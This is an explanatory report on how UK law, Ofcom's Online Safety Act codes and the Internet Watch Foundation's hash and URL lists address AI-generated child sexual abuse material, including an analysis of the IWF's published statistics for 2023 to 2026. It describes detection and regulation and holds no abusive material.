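# Ofcom, the Internet Watch Foundation and AI-generated child sexual abuse material

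## Ofcom, the Internet Watch Foundation and the law on AI-generated images

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images, videos and other content relating to the sexual abuse of children that are criminal under UK law. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with generative AI, including material that uses the likeness of a real child. Three bodies work to keep it off the sites and apps that people in the UK use. Parliament set companies' duties in the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes of practice on how to meet those duties and can fine companies that fail to. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity with no power to issue fines, finds and assesses the material and supplies companies with lists of known images and web addresses. Ofcom relies on others for such lists.

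### The Online Safety Act and Ofcom's codes

The Act applies to search services and to user-to-user services, which are sites and apps where people can encounter content that other users generate, upload or share. The law firm HSF Kramer explains in *Online Safety Act illegal harms codes of practice is now in force* that the duties also bind foreign providers if many people in the UK use their service, if they aim it at the UK market, or if it puts people in the UK at real risk of harm.

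A provider must first assess the risk of illegal content on its service. Section 10 of the Act then requires user-to-user services to take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering such content, and to run systems designed to "swiftly take down" any they learn of. Search services must minimise the risk that users encounter it.

Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) sets out the test moderators should apply. Content counts as illegal where there are reasonable grounds to infer that someone's conduct and state of mind match an offence, and no reasonable grounds to infer a defence. This is a lower standard than the criminal courts' "beyond reasonable doubt", and a platform does not have to wait for a conviction before it removes an image. A provider can also skip the legal judgement if its own terms ban a wider range of content than the law does and it enforces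 them properly. For example, a service that bans every sexual image of a child, drawn or photographic, does not need to work out which offence an AI-generated picture falls under.

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires Ofcom to issue a code of practice on child sexual exploitation and abuse. The first codes on illegal content took effect on 17 March 2025. Under section 49 of the Act, a provider that uses the measures a code recommends for a duty "is to be treated as complying" with that duty. Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures* likens this to a "safe harbour".

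Companies may use measures other than those in the codes. On the Act's parallel codes for the protection of children, the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Online safety* (2025) that providers must keep a record of any alternatives they use. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK intimate image abuse rules sharpen expectations for platforms, search engines*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex that providers must also be able to show that the alternatives meet the same duties. Under section 49, such providers must pay particular regard to users' privacy and freedom of expression. When Ofcom judges the alternatives, it must consider how far they extend across all areas of the service.

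Under the safe harbour, a company that adopts every measure in a code that applies to it has met the duty, and Ofcom cannot penalise it under that duty for leaving out something the code never mentioned. If a code recommends tools that recognise only known CSAM (material already assessed and listed), a company can comply in full and still miss images that nobody has seen before. In the Internet Watch Foundation's *Trustees’ Annual Report & Accounts* (2025), the IWF's chair, Catherine Brown, welcomed Ofcom's measures against known material but urged the regulator and the government to be more ambitious.

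Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Senior managers may face criminal liability in some situations, for example if they fail to ensure that their company answers Ofcom's requests for information.

### The Internet Watch Foundation

The internet industry created the IWF in 1996 as a self-regulatory body, and it became a registered charity in December 2004. It runs a hotline where anyone can report suspected CSAM anonymously, and its analysts also search the internet. Those searches produced 63% of the reports it assessed in 2024. In 2025 the IWF assessed 451,210 reports and confirmed that 311,610 of them contained or led to CSAM, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. A report is usually a single web address, which may hold one image or thousands,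 so these totals are not counts of images.

Most of the IWF's money comes from technology companies. Subscription fees made up £4.86 million of its £7.05 million income in the year to March 2025, or 69%, according to its accounts. Its 210 members pay on a sliding scale. The IWF's *Consultation response form*, sent to Ofcom during the consultation on the first codes, put the lowest fee at £1,040 a year and listed Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap, X and Discord among the members. The Home Office gave £526,000 in 2024–25, and Nominet, which runs the .uk domain, gave £795,000. More recently, the subscription platform OnlyFans donated £250,000 for a data team, according to the IWF's *Partnerships* page. Industry representatives hold three of the eleven seats on the board.

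Several of the IWF's paying members are companies that Ofcom regulates. The IWF also supplies a product that Ofcom's codes encourage companies to use, and it campaigns for changes in the law. Membership fees give the charity a reason to stay on good terms with platforms, while demand for its lists gives it a reason to favour rules that call for them. The second incentive is weaker where small firms are concerned, because they can use the IWF's free tool, Image Intercept, to check uploads against its list of image fingerprints without joining.

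The IWF is the only organisation outside law enforcement with access to the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID), and it has graded more than two million of the database's images, according to Ofcom's announcement of a new agreement with the charity (Ofcom, 2026). The Home Office developed CAID to hold the known CSAM that UK police find during investigations, and it now contains millions of files. The Home Office also pays for the IWF team that grades the images.

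Outside scrutiny comes mainly from inspections of the hotline by a team under a retired High Court judge. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Audits and inspections* page says these take place every two years, although three years separated the 2019 and 2022 inspections. In November 2022 Sir Mark Hedley led a team that included a cybersecurity specialist, a clinical psychologist and a police expert on CAID. The inspection report (2022) says that quality assurance staff probably consider every decision and intervene in 8% to 10% of cases, mostly over technical errors. The inspectors judged the work excellent. They also noted that age is hard to estimate, since a 14-year-old can look 18 and an adult can look 14. Analysts are cautious about anyone who appears to be 15 or older.

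The inspectors called the procedure for appealing against a takedown order untested, because nobody had ever used it. That inspection also took place before the IWF published its first report on AI-generated imagery in 2023, so it offers reassurance about the grading of CSAM in general but not about how reliably analysts can tell a generated image from a photograph.

An older criticism concerns legitimacy more than accuracy. The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF audited on human rights* acknowledges that critics had accused the IWF of exercising powers of censorship without the authority of government, police or courts. In response, the IWF commissioned a human rights audit from Lord Macdonald, a former Director of Public Prosecutions, and published it in 2014.

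### Why AI-generated images are already illegal

AI-generated CSAM was already a crime in the UK under existing law. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs of children and "pseudo-photographs", which are images made by computer graphics or any other means that appear to be photographs. Making, distributing or possessing one is an offence, however it was made. The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that the definition includes AI-generated images.

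According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, prosecutors should treat an image as a photograph if it would look like one when printed. If it would not, it may still be a "prohibited image" under section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which covers possession of non-photographic material such as drawings, cartoons and less realistic computer graphics. This offence is narrower, because the image must be pornographic, must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and must show certain things that the section lists. The two categories do not overlap, because the 2009 Act excludes indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs. The section 62 offence applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, while Scotland deals with indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs under the Civic Government (Scotland) Act 1982.

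Which offence applies depends on how realistic an image looks, which is a poor guide to whether there is a real victim. In the College of Policing's *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material*, investigators in the case of the offender Hugh Nelson recall that the images looked like cartoons and would typically have been classed as prohibited images, even though real children had been affected. The Youth Justice Legal Centre's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* also warns that children who use AI tools may face charges for conduct that Parliament did not have in mind when it wrote the statutes.

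For sentencing, courts grade indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs as Category A (penetrative sexual activity, sexual activity with an animal, or sadism), Category B (non-penetrative sexual activity) or Category C (other indecent images).

Until recently the law covered the images but not the software used to make them. The Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model or other tool made or adapted to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence relies on the same two classes of image, except in Scotland, where it covers only photographs and pseudo-photographs. According to the text of the Act, the offence did not come into force at Royal Assent.

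Courts have read the word "make" in the 1978 Act so broadly that downloading an image or opening an email attachment can count. People whose job is to look for CSAM could therefore commit an offence by doing it. The IWF's analysts work under a memorandum between prosecutors and police chiefs, which the charity says protects them from prosecution. Parliament gave Ofcom's staff a defence in the Online Safety Act.

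### Exact and perceptual hashes

Platforms have no such general protection, and they need a way to recognise illegal images without keeping copies of them. They can use hashes, which are short strings that software computes from files. A hash identifies a file without containing the picture. Once a trained assessor has judged an image to be CSAM, the IWF can add the image's hash to a list and share the list with companies. Their systems compute the hash of each new upload and check it against the list, which held 2,883,015 hashes at the end of 2024.

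An exact hash depends on every bit of the file, so identical files always produce the same string. If a website compresses or resizes a copy, the copy's hash is completely different, even if a person could see no change. Exact hashes therefore very rarely match the wrong file, but they miss altered copies.

Software computes a perceptual hash from a picture's broad visual structure, such as its pattern of light and dark, so similar pictures get similar hashes. In a simple version, each hash is a row of 64 ones and zeros, and the system counts the positions at which two hashes differ. If the count is within a set threshold, such as eight, the system treats the pictures as a match. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also produces more false matches with innocent pictures.

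Both methods compare an upload with entries already on the list. A newly generated AI image usually has no match there, so neither kind of hash will detect it until someone has found it, assessed it and added it.

### The memorandum between Ofcom and the IWF

Ofcom and the IWF signed a memorandum of understanding in November 2025 and announced it on 29 January 2026. They have not published the text. In its announcement, Ofcom said only that the agreement lays the groundwork for the IWF to assist it, that IWF data will inform its policy and its understanding of new threats, and that the two will work together to make companies comply with the Act. Figueiredo (2026), in *Partnership between UK online safety regulator and IWF*, reports that MLex understands the memorandum to contain the legal framework for this joint work. Before the announcement, the IWF had already helped Ofcom identify the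 services most at risk of hosting CSAM. The IWF describes itself as a "key strategic advisor" to Ofcom.

On 30 January, the day after the announcement, Ofcom received a freedom of information request for the memorandum and any annexes. It took extra time to consider the public interest and refused the request on 17 March. Its response, *Freedom of Information request* (2026), relies on section 31(1)(a) of the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which exempts information whose release would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. Ofcom argued that the memorandum describes how the two bodies work together, and that offenders who knew these details might try to get around the measures in place.

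That exemption is qualified, so Ofcom had to weigh the harm against the case for openness. It listed one factor in favour of disclosure: "Open policy making and public confidence in regulated activities". The requester could ask for an internal review and then complain to the Information Commissioner.

Ofcom's reasoning is plausible for operational details, such as how the IWF passes on intelligence about a particular service, but less persuasive for the other terms such an agreement might contain. An offender would gain little from knowing how the two organisations handle conflicts of interest, or what standards the IWF's data must meet before Ofcom relies on it. The public interest in those terms is considerable, because the IWF advises Ofcom while taking most of its income from subscriptions, some paid by companies that Ofcom regulates. The refusal letter does not discuss releasing a redacted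 version. Prosecutors and police chiefs, by contrast, have published the memorandum that protects the IWF's analysts.

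## How hash lists and URL lists work under Ofcom's codes

Three measures in Ofcom's codes deal with lists of known CSAM. ICU C9 covers images on user-to-user services, ICU C10 covers links that users post there, and ICS C7 covers search results. A company that follows the measures gets the safe harbour.

### From a report to a match

When someone reports a web page containing an image to the IWF's hotline, an analyst decides whether the image is criminal under UK law. If it is, the analyst grades it A, B or C, software computes its hashes, and the IWF adds them to its hash list. An AI-generated image can go through the same process as a photograph.

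A platform that uses the list then fetches the new version. Some weeks later, one of its users uploads a smaller copy of the picture. The platform's software computes a perceptual hash of the upload and reports a match because the hash differs only slightly from the one on the list. The platform blocks the upload or takes it down, and a human moderator may look at it.

Under ICU C9 of Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2025), a provider should use perceptual hash matching, so a tool that finds only identical files is not enough. Ofcom later defined the term in its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026), excluding any technology that compares images through machine learning.

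When a provider first switches the system on, it should check everything already on the service "within a reasonable time". It should check new uploads before users in the UK can see them, or as soon as practicable afterwards. Ofcom wants the hashes to cover the full range of material that is illegal in the UK, whatever its grade, including indecent images that show no sexual activity.

Under ICU C9, providers should regularly obtain and use the latest hash list, but the measure does not specify whether they should recheck old uploads against it. If a user uploads a newly generated image on Monday and the IWF adds its hash on Friday, Monday's check will have missed it. This matters a good deal for AI-generated CSAM because every such image starts out unlisted.

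### Onto the URL list and off it

The same report also gives the IWF a web address, which it can put on its URL list while the image is still online. An entry may be a single page or a whole domain, but under ICU C10 a domain belongs on the list only if it is "entirely or predominantly" dedicated to CSAM. Every link to a listed domain will match. If only one page of a large photo-hosting site shows abuse, the list should contain that page alone, so links to the rest of the site will not match.

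When a user posts a link, the platform's software compares it with the list. A link matches if it is identical to a listed address or contains a listed domain, and the platform should then block it or swiftly take it down. URL matching uses no similarity threshold, so ICU C10 omits the performance reviews and human checks in ICU C9.

Once the hosting company removes a page, its entry on the URL list is out of date. The supplier should regularly review the list and delete entries that no longer lead to CSAM, and platforms should keep fetching the latest version. A platform with an old copy would go on blocking links to pages that are now harmless and would fail to block links to newly listed pages. Hashes do not go out of date, because the picture remains illegal wherever it appears, so a supplier needs to remove a hash only if someone listed it by mistake.

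A URL list also has an advantage with AI-generated images, because it covers a page regardless of which images are on it. Links to a listed page still match when new images are added, even if no hash list contains those images.

Under ICS C7, search providers should likewise remove listed CSAM URLs from their results. This makes the pages harder to find, but they stay online until their hosts remove them.

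### Which services the measures cover

Whether ICU C9 and ICU C10 apply to a service depends on its size, type and level of risk. The relevant risk is of CSAM images for ICU C9 and of links to CSAM for ICU C10. Ofcom counts a service as large if it has more than seven million monthly active users in the UK.

| Service | ICU C9 (images) | ICU C10 (links) |
|---|---|---|
| Large service | Medium or high risk | Medium or high risk |
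| Other service with more than 700,000 monthly UK users | High risk | High risk |
| Smaller file-storage or file-sharing service | High risk | Not covered |
| Any other smaller service | Not covered | Not covered |

A forum with 500,000 UK users therefore falls outside both measures, even if its risk is high. The hash-matching rule covers small file-sharing services only if they are at high risk. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Online Safety Act* (2025) overstated the rule on the day the codes took effect, when it predicted that "all" file-storage and file-sharing services would have to use hash matching, whatever their size.

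Each provider assesses its own level of risk, which gives it some influence over whether the measures apply to it. Ofcom can challenge an assessment, as it did with one of the file-sharing services discussed below.

Ofcom has replaced the user-to-user code twice since March 2025, on 30 September and 2 November 2026, according to Ofcom's *Online safety regulatory documents and guidance*. The changes added measures on intimate image abuse and on responding to crises. A consolidated draft from June 2026 includes both additions and keeps the wording of ICU C9 and ICU C10 the same. The 2026 amendments to the search code likewise added a measure after ICS C7 without changing ICS C7. A wider version of hash matching was still before Parliament in November 2026, as Murray (2026) told MPs in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*.

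### Who can supply a list

Neither ICU C9 nor ICU C10 names the IWF. Providers should get their lists from one or more persons "with expertise in the identification of CSAM". For hash lists, Ofcom adds that the supplier should have arrangements to:

- identify suspected CSAM;
- make sure, as far as possible, that material really is CSAM before adding its hash;
- avoid plain discrimination on the basis of protected characteristics, such as race or sex, when identifying or assessing material;
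- update the database regularly;
- review suspected mistakes and remove hashes where appropriate;
- protect the database from unauthorised access, interference or exploitation, including by its own staff.

The conditions for URL lists are almost the same, except that the supplier should regularly review every entry, because pages change.

Neither measure sets up a register of approved suppliers, so each provider has to satisfy itself that its supplier qualifies. A provider can combine several lists. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, for example, maintains hash lists. A provider can also add hashes of CSAM that its own moderators have found, if it checks them properly and corrects mistakes.

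The IWF is still an obvious choice for a company with users in the UK. Its analysts apply UK law, and an organisation that applies another country's law might leave out images that are criminal only in the UK. The price is unlikely to deter most companies, because the IWF has a low minimum fee and offers small firms a free tool.

Ofcom's reliance on the IWF is therefore practical rather than legal. A company can comply without dealing with the IWF, but companies that use its lists depend on its judgement. If an analyst lists a lawful picture by mistake, every platform that uses the list may take down copies of it. A moderator who reviews a match can see the upload but not the original, because the list contains only hashes.

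Users who think a platform has made a mistake can appeal to the platform. If the appeal succeeds, the platform should restore the content where appropriate and try to stop its software from removing it again. The supplier is responsible for correcting the list, and other platforms will keep matching the picture until it does.

### Precision and recall

A provider that uses perceptual hashes has to decide how similar two pictures must be to count as a match. Under ICU C9, this threshold should strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall". Precision is the share of matches that are correct, and recall is the share of the target material that the system finds.

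Suppose a platform receives 10 million uploads, of which 100 are known CSAM. It can choose a strict setting or a looser one.

| Setting | Known CSAM found | Known CSAM missed | False matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95 | 5 | 10 | 95 of 105, or about 90% | 95% |
| Looser | 99 | 1 | 100 | 99 of 199, or about 50% | 99% |

The looser setting finds four more illegal images and produces 90 more false matches. It wrongly flags only about one in every 100,000 innocent uploads, but half its matches are wrong because innocent uploads are so much more common than known CSAM.

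The looser setting would be much more precise on a service where known CSAM made up a larger share of uploads. If 1,000 of the 10 million uploads were known CSAM, it would find about 990 of them and still produce about 100 false matches, a precision of about 91%. A setting that suits a high-risk file-sharing service may therefore work badly on a mainstream social network.

Ofcom does not set a minimum for either measure. It asks providers to take into account:

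- the risk of CSAM images on the service, including any available information about how common they are;
- the proportion of matches that are false;
- how well the provider's other checks catch false matches;
- the importance of keeping false matches out of reports to the National Crime Agency or its foreign counterparts.

The last of these matters because a false report could make an innocent person a suspect. In the example, a moderator could quickly check all 199 matches from the looser setting, so the platform could detect the four extra images without wrongly reporting anyone. With 100 times as many uploads and the same error rate, there would be about 10,000 false matches, and choosing a setting would be harder.

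Providers should review the system's performance at least every six months and keep a written record of how they chose the balance. Human moderators should check "an appropriate proportion" of matches, starting with those most likely to be wrong. Ofcom does not give a percentage. Providers should devote more resources to review if the technology is less accurate.

High recall for known CSAM is little evidence that a system can detect newly generated images. If the 10 million uploads also included 50 AI-generated images that nobody had listed, the system would probably miss all 50, and its recall for known CSAM would still be 99%.

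### Costs and benefits

Ofcom was more specific about hash matching than about most other kinds of moderation. *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024), the statement that accompanied Ofcom's first codes, explains that Ofcom considered prescribing in detail how moderation systems should work or what results they should achieve. Ofcom rejected both options for moderation in general because it lacked the evidence to set such rules, experts did not agree on the best approach, and a mistake could make users less safe. Automated detection, mainly of CSAM, was one of the exceptions.

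According to Ofcom, the trade body techUK and the Mid Size Platform Group found the proposed moderation measures too prescriptive, while the technology company Logically wanted more detail. The National Crime Agency asked for clearer minimum standards on how much companies should invest in moderation.

In 2024, Ofcom estimated that building a hash-matching system would cost £17,000 to £339,000, excluding maintenance, technology and moderation. The lowest estimate is about 16 times the IWF's lowest annual fee, so the hash list may be one of the smaller costs for a small company. The measure applies to high-risk file-sharing services of any size, and some may have very little revenue. A free tool such as Image Intercept could help these services considerably.

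In favour of automated tools, Ofcom expects them to detect illegal content quickly and accurately. It accepts that moderation on a very large service cannot guarantee that users will never see illegal content, but it considers that good systems can significantly reduce the risk. The argument is fairly strong for known CSAM, because an analyst has to assess an image only once before any number of platforms can recognise copies of it. Each copy they stop spares the person in the picture from having it circulate further. The argument is weaker for AI-generated images that are rarely shared more than once, because a hash is useful only when a copy appears.

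### The enforcement programme on file-sharing services

On 17 March 2025, the day the codes took effect, Ofcom opened an enforcement programme covering CSAM on file-sharing and file-storage services. That June it began investigating seven file-sharing services, the trade publication Decision Marketing reported.

1Fichier, Gofile and Pixeldrain adopted hash matching after Ofcom intervened. Ofcom found that Pixeldrain's provider had not at first taken appropriate measures against the risk of CSAM, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom updates enforcement programme on CSAM risks in file-sharing services*. The provider then revised its risk assessment and introduced perceptual hash matching, and Ofcom took no further action.

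Other companies left the UK market instead. Ofcom (2025) reported improvements across "dozens of platforms" and said that several services had blocked UK users or closed down. It dropped one investigation after the service became unavailable in the UK. Blocking UK users keeps them away from the site's content, but if the site stays open elsewhere, images of victims can continue to circulate there.

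Ofcom also fined the provider of one file-sharing service £20,000, according to its *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026). The fine was for failing to comply with two information requests, so it did not settle whether the service had done enough about CSAM. Ofcom was still investigating that question when Digital Watch reported the outcome for Pixeldrain.

The programme clearly changed what some companies do. It is harder to tell how much CSAM it removed, because Ofcom's announcements describe platforms rather than images. Companies should have better figures, because a provider that follows ICU C9 keeps statistics on how many matches its moderators reviewed and how many were false. Ofcom has the power to demand this information, and publishing totals would make the programme's benefits easier to judge.

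### Private messages and technical feasibility

ICU C9 and ICU C10 cover only content that users communicate publicly. Section 232 of the Online Safety Act lists factors to consider when deciding whether content is public, including how many people in the UK can access it, what restrictions there are on access, and how easily people can forward it. A file behind a link that anyone can open may therefore count as public even if its owner never advertised it.

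When Ofcom published the measures in December 2024, the children's charity NSPCC warned that they could create a loophole for abuse in private messages. The concern is reasonable, since CSAM harms the child as much in a private chat as on a public page. But Ofcom had little choice about leaving private messages out, because Schedule 4 to the Act prevents it from using a code to recommend proactive technology, such as hash matching, that analyses private content. Parliament would have to change the Act for the codes to cover private messages.

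Private messages are not entirely exempt from the Act. If a user complains about an illegal image in a private chat, the provider should treat the complaint as a reason to suspect illegal content and review the image. A provider can also choose to scan private messages, subject to privacy and data protection law.

Ofcom itself chose the second limit, which is that providers should use the technology under both measures only "where technically feasible". It put a similar exception into ICU C2, the basic measure on taking down illegal content, which applies to every user-to-user service. These exceptions are sensible because some services, including those with end-to-end encryption, may be unable to see or remove what their users share, and would then have no way to follow a code without them.

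Feasibility depends partly on how a company has built its service. A company that never developed the means to inspect or remove content could rely on the exception, while a competitor that had developed them would have to pay for hash matching. In ICU C9, Ofcom does not ask a provider to record why it considers the technology infeasible or to work towards making it feasible. Such a record would be a modest addition, since Ofcom already asks for written records of the matching threshold and the policy on human review in the same measure. Ofcom left the exception out of its 2026 measure on hash matching for intimate images in search results, so it does not regard the exception as necessary everywhere.

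However, removing the phrase would do little about encrypted private messages, because Schedule 4 would still keep them outside the measures. For those messages, Ofcom has a separate power under the Act to issue a Technology Notice, which can require a particular provider to use accredited technology to find CSAM in private as well as public content, according to its annual report on these notices. Ofcom published its guidance on the notices on 8 May 2026, along with its advice to the government on the minimum accuracy the technology should meet.

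## What the Internet Watch Foundation's reports on AI-generated imagery found

The IWF publishes two sets of figures on the AI-generated CSAM it has found: snapshots of what users posted to one forum in a month, and annual totals of what its hotline confirmed. The annual totals do not include the snapshot figures.

The IWF began recording AI-generated child sexual abuse material in May 2023 and soon carried out a five-week study, described in its *Prime Minister must act on threat of AI*. By June it had confirmed seven web pages containing the material, according to its *Threat of AI-generated content* (2023).

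### Two snapshots of one forum

In September 2023, users of one dark web forum devoted to CSAM posted 20,254 AI-generated images. (The dark web is the part of the web that people need special software to reach.) The IWF set aside 9,146 images that showed no children or were clearly lawful. Twelve analysts then spent a combined 87.5 hours on the other 11,108, or about 28 seconds per image. They judged 2,978 to be criminal: 2,562 realistic pseudo-photographs and 416 non-photographic prohibited images.

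The Internet Watch Foundation's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) placed 22% of the pseudo-photographs from the forum in Category A, the most severe grade. Of all the CSAM the IWF recorded in 2022, 20% was Category A, so the AI-generated material on the forum was about as severe as CSAM in general. The IWF acknowledged that the forum's users tended to prefer less severe imagery and images of girls, and that a few prolific users had posted large batches.

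The IWF returned to the forum for 30 days in March and April 2024 and published the results that July in *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?* (2024). It found 13,906 AI-generated images, 31% fewer than in the first snapshot. Removing duplicates left 12,148, which twelve analysts spent 130.5 hours assessing. They judged 3,512 to be criminal, 18% more than in the first snapshot. These were 2,985 pseudo-photographs, 32% of them in Category A, and 527 prohibited images.

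Criminal images rose from 15% of everything posted in the 2023 snapshot to 25% in the 2024 snapshot. The IWF reports a smaller rise, from 27% to 29%, because it counts criminal images as a share of those assessed, and its analysts assessed only the more suspicious images in 2023 but every unique image in 2024.

The IWF suggested that better technology and more skilled users could explain the rise in Category A material. A change in who was posting could also explain it, because a few people still posted large batches and they were not all the same people as before.

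Most of the images in both snapshots were lawful, but in 2024 analysts considered 2,980 of the lawful images of children to be sexually exploitative. A list limited to CSAM would leave these out.

### The first videos and finds on the open web

The second snapshot included nine deepfake videos, which are real videos altered with AI, for example to show a different person's face. Analysts had found none on the forum six months earlier. They also found an 18-second video on the open web that was entirely AI-generated and visibly flawed, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a ‘stark vision of the future’* (2024).

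Between April 2023 and March 2024, the IWF handled 375 reports containing AI-generated content, 70 of which contained criminal material. Almost all concerned the open web. Most came from members of the public, who are more likely to come across open web pages than dark web forums, so the figures do not show where most of the material is.

Over the next six months, the IWF recorded 74 reports of criminal AI-generated imagery, more than in the whole of the previous year. All but one concerned the open web, according to the IWF's *Public exposure to ‘chilling’ AI child sexual abuse images and videos increases*.

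### The annual totals

The annual figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation's data for 2023, its *AI-generated child sexual abuse* for 2024 and its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* for 2025. "Realistic" material here means material that meets the legal test for pseudo-photographs.

| AI-generated material confirmed by the IWF | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic material | 42 | 193 | 491 |
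| Realistic images and videos | Not given | 7,063 | 8,029 |
| Of these, videos | Not given | 13 | 3,443 |
| Of these, still images | Not given | About 7,050 | 4,586 |
| Prohibited images and videos | Not given | 581 | 82 |

Reports rose by 154% in 2025, but the number of images and videos rose by only 14%, because the average report led to about 16 files, down from about 37 in 2024.

In January 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) reported 3,440 AI-generated videos found in 2025. The IWF later revised this to 3,443, a rise of 26,385% on the 13 found in 2024. Because the 2024 count is so small, a few more videos that year would have changed the percentage a lot. The 13 appear to exclude the nine from the forum snapshot, and adding them would cut the rise to about 15,550%.

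The increase was clearly large. The Japan Times reported that the IWF found 1,286 AI-generated videos in the first half of 2025. That leaves about 2,150 of the year's total for the second half.

### Why the count of still images fell

The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) announced the 14% rise in images and videos combined. Since the IWF found 3,430 more videos than in 2024, it must have found fewer still images. Its page *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* confirms the figure of 4,586 still images, about 35% fewer than in 2024.

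The IWF's published totals differ slightly. It gives 15,036 realistic images and videos for 2024 and 2025 together, which implies 7,007 for 2024 instead of 7,063. The discrepancy makes little difference, since the number of still images fell by 34% using the lower figure.

The totals for the two years are comparable in that both count files that met the same legal test. If prohibited material is included, the total rose by only 6%, from 7,644 to 8,111. The totals are less useful for comparing how much material people were making, because they also depend on what the public reports and where analysts look. The IWF's own searches produced 287,152 of its confirmed reports in 2025, or 92%, according to its *Where Our Reports Come From*. In 2023 the IWF noted that it could find more AI-generated material by searching for it, but that this would leave less time to search places known to contain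 images of real children.

The fall in the count is weak evidence that people made fewer AI-generated images. IWF analysts have seen signs that people who make this material may be moving from still images to video, although the IWF does not record this. Analysts may also be recognising fewer AI-generated images. In 2024 they labelled an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata (the information stored with a file) suggested it, and the IWF warned that the true number could be higher.

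### Severity

In 2025, 65% of AI-generated videos were in Category A, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. The share for AI-generated videos was 78% in the first half of the year, which implies about 57% in the second half, even though the number of AI-generated Category A videos rose.

AI-generated still images were more likely than others to be in Category A, the most severe category (23% against 15%), but also more likely to be in the least severe (64% against 50%). The IWF puts the Category A share of AI-generated images at 33% for 2024 and 2025 together. If the 2025 share was 23%, the 2024 share must have been about 40%, so the still images found in 2025 were less severe on the whole than those found in 2024.

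Category A material made up roughly 40% of images and videos combined in both 2024 and 2025. Nearly all of it was images in 2024, but about two-thirds was video in 2025.

The number of AI-generated videos grew extremely fast, but the total number of AI-generated files grew by 14% between 2024 and 2025, and their overall severity hardly changed. The Internet Watch Foundation's chief executive, Kerry Smith, nevertheless wrote in the foreword to *Harm without limits* (2026) that the volume and severity of AI imagery had "increased exponentially" since October 2023.

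### A small share of confirmed CSAM

The 491 reports with realistic AI-generated material made up about 0.16% of the 311,610 reports that the IWF confirmed in 2025. The IWF first announced a total of 312,030 in January 2026, which gives the same percentage. The share in 2024 was 0.07%.

The share is larger for individual files. AI-generated material made up 1% of the 449,298 criminal images and 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos that the IWF recorded in 2025, or 1.6% of the two combined. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* gives the video total.

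The 1% figure for images is very sensitive to labelling mistakes. Analysts recorded 444,712 criminal images without identifying them as AI-generated. If 1% of those were AI-generated, the true number of AI-generated images would be almost twice the published number.

These figures also cannot show how common AI-generated CSAM is across the internet. The *IWF Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026) warns against treating its findings as "a measure of global prevalence". Analysts cannot search end-to-end encrypted chats, peer-to-peer networks or most material behind a paywall. AI-generated images could make up a larger or smaller share of CSAM there.

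### The first half of 2026

The count of still images rose again in 2026. In October, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) reported in *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* that analysts had found more AI-generated images in the first six months of the year than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the totals as 6,310 and 4,512. The IWF's published figure for 2025 is 4,586, which makes the rise 38% rather than 40%.

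The new figures cover only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), a Ukrainian news report based on the Guardian's coverage. The half-year total is below the roughly 7,000 images found in 2024, but at the same pace the IWF would find about 12,600 in 2026, around 80% more than in 2024.

Children are also reporting more faked images of themselves. Report Remove, a confidential service for under-18s in the UK, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. The reports are based on what the children believed, and some of the images may have been edited without AI, so these figures should not be added to the IWF's counts of AI-generated files.

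### Telling generated images from photographs

In the first forum snapshot, 82% of the assessed images were realistic enough to count as pseudo-photographs if they were criminal, compared with 90% in the second. These figures do not measure how often analysts mistake AI-generated images for photographs, because the analysts knew that every image in the snapshots was AI-generated.

Analysts disagreed about how hard it was to tell AI-generated images from real ones in 2023. One called AI-generated images "quite simple to spot", while another said they would have struggled with some of them even after learning the common flaws. By 2025, analysts could no longer rely on the polished look that had often given these images away.

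Smith wrote in 2026 that analysts can often identify some AI imagery only because they recognise the victim and know the scene never happened. That knowledge is little help when the analysts have never seen the child before, or when the child does not exist.

An image can still go on the hash list despite such a mistake, because the list also includes realistic AI-generated images. But the mistake makes the statistics less accurate and could lead police to search for a child who does not exist.

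### Real children and the harm to them

Many AI-generated images show real people. In 2023 the IWF found images of known abuse victims, of famous children and of celebrities made to look like children. Its 2024 study found that one offender had shared links to AI models for producing images of 128 named victims.

One survivor, whom the IWF calls Olivia, suffered abuse between the ages of three and eight and is now in her twenties. Offenders have used images of that abuse to build AI models of her. Even after police rescue a child and arrest the abuser, people can go on making new images of the victim for years.

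Girls appeared in 97% of the AI-generated images that the IWF assessed in 2025. The number of images does not measure how many children were affected, because one child can appear in many of them.

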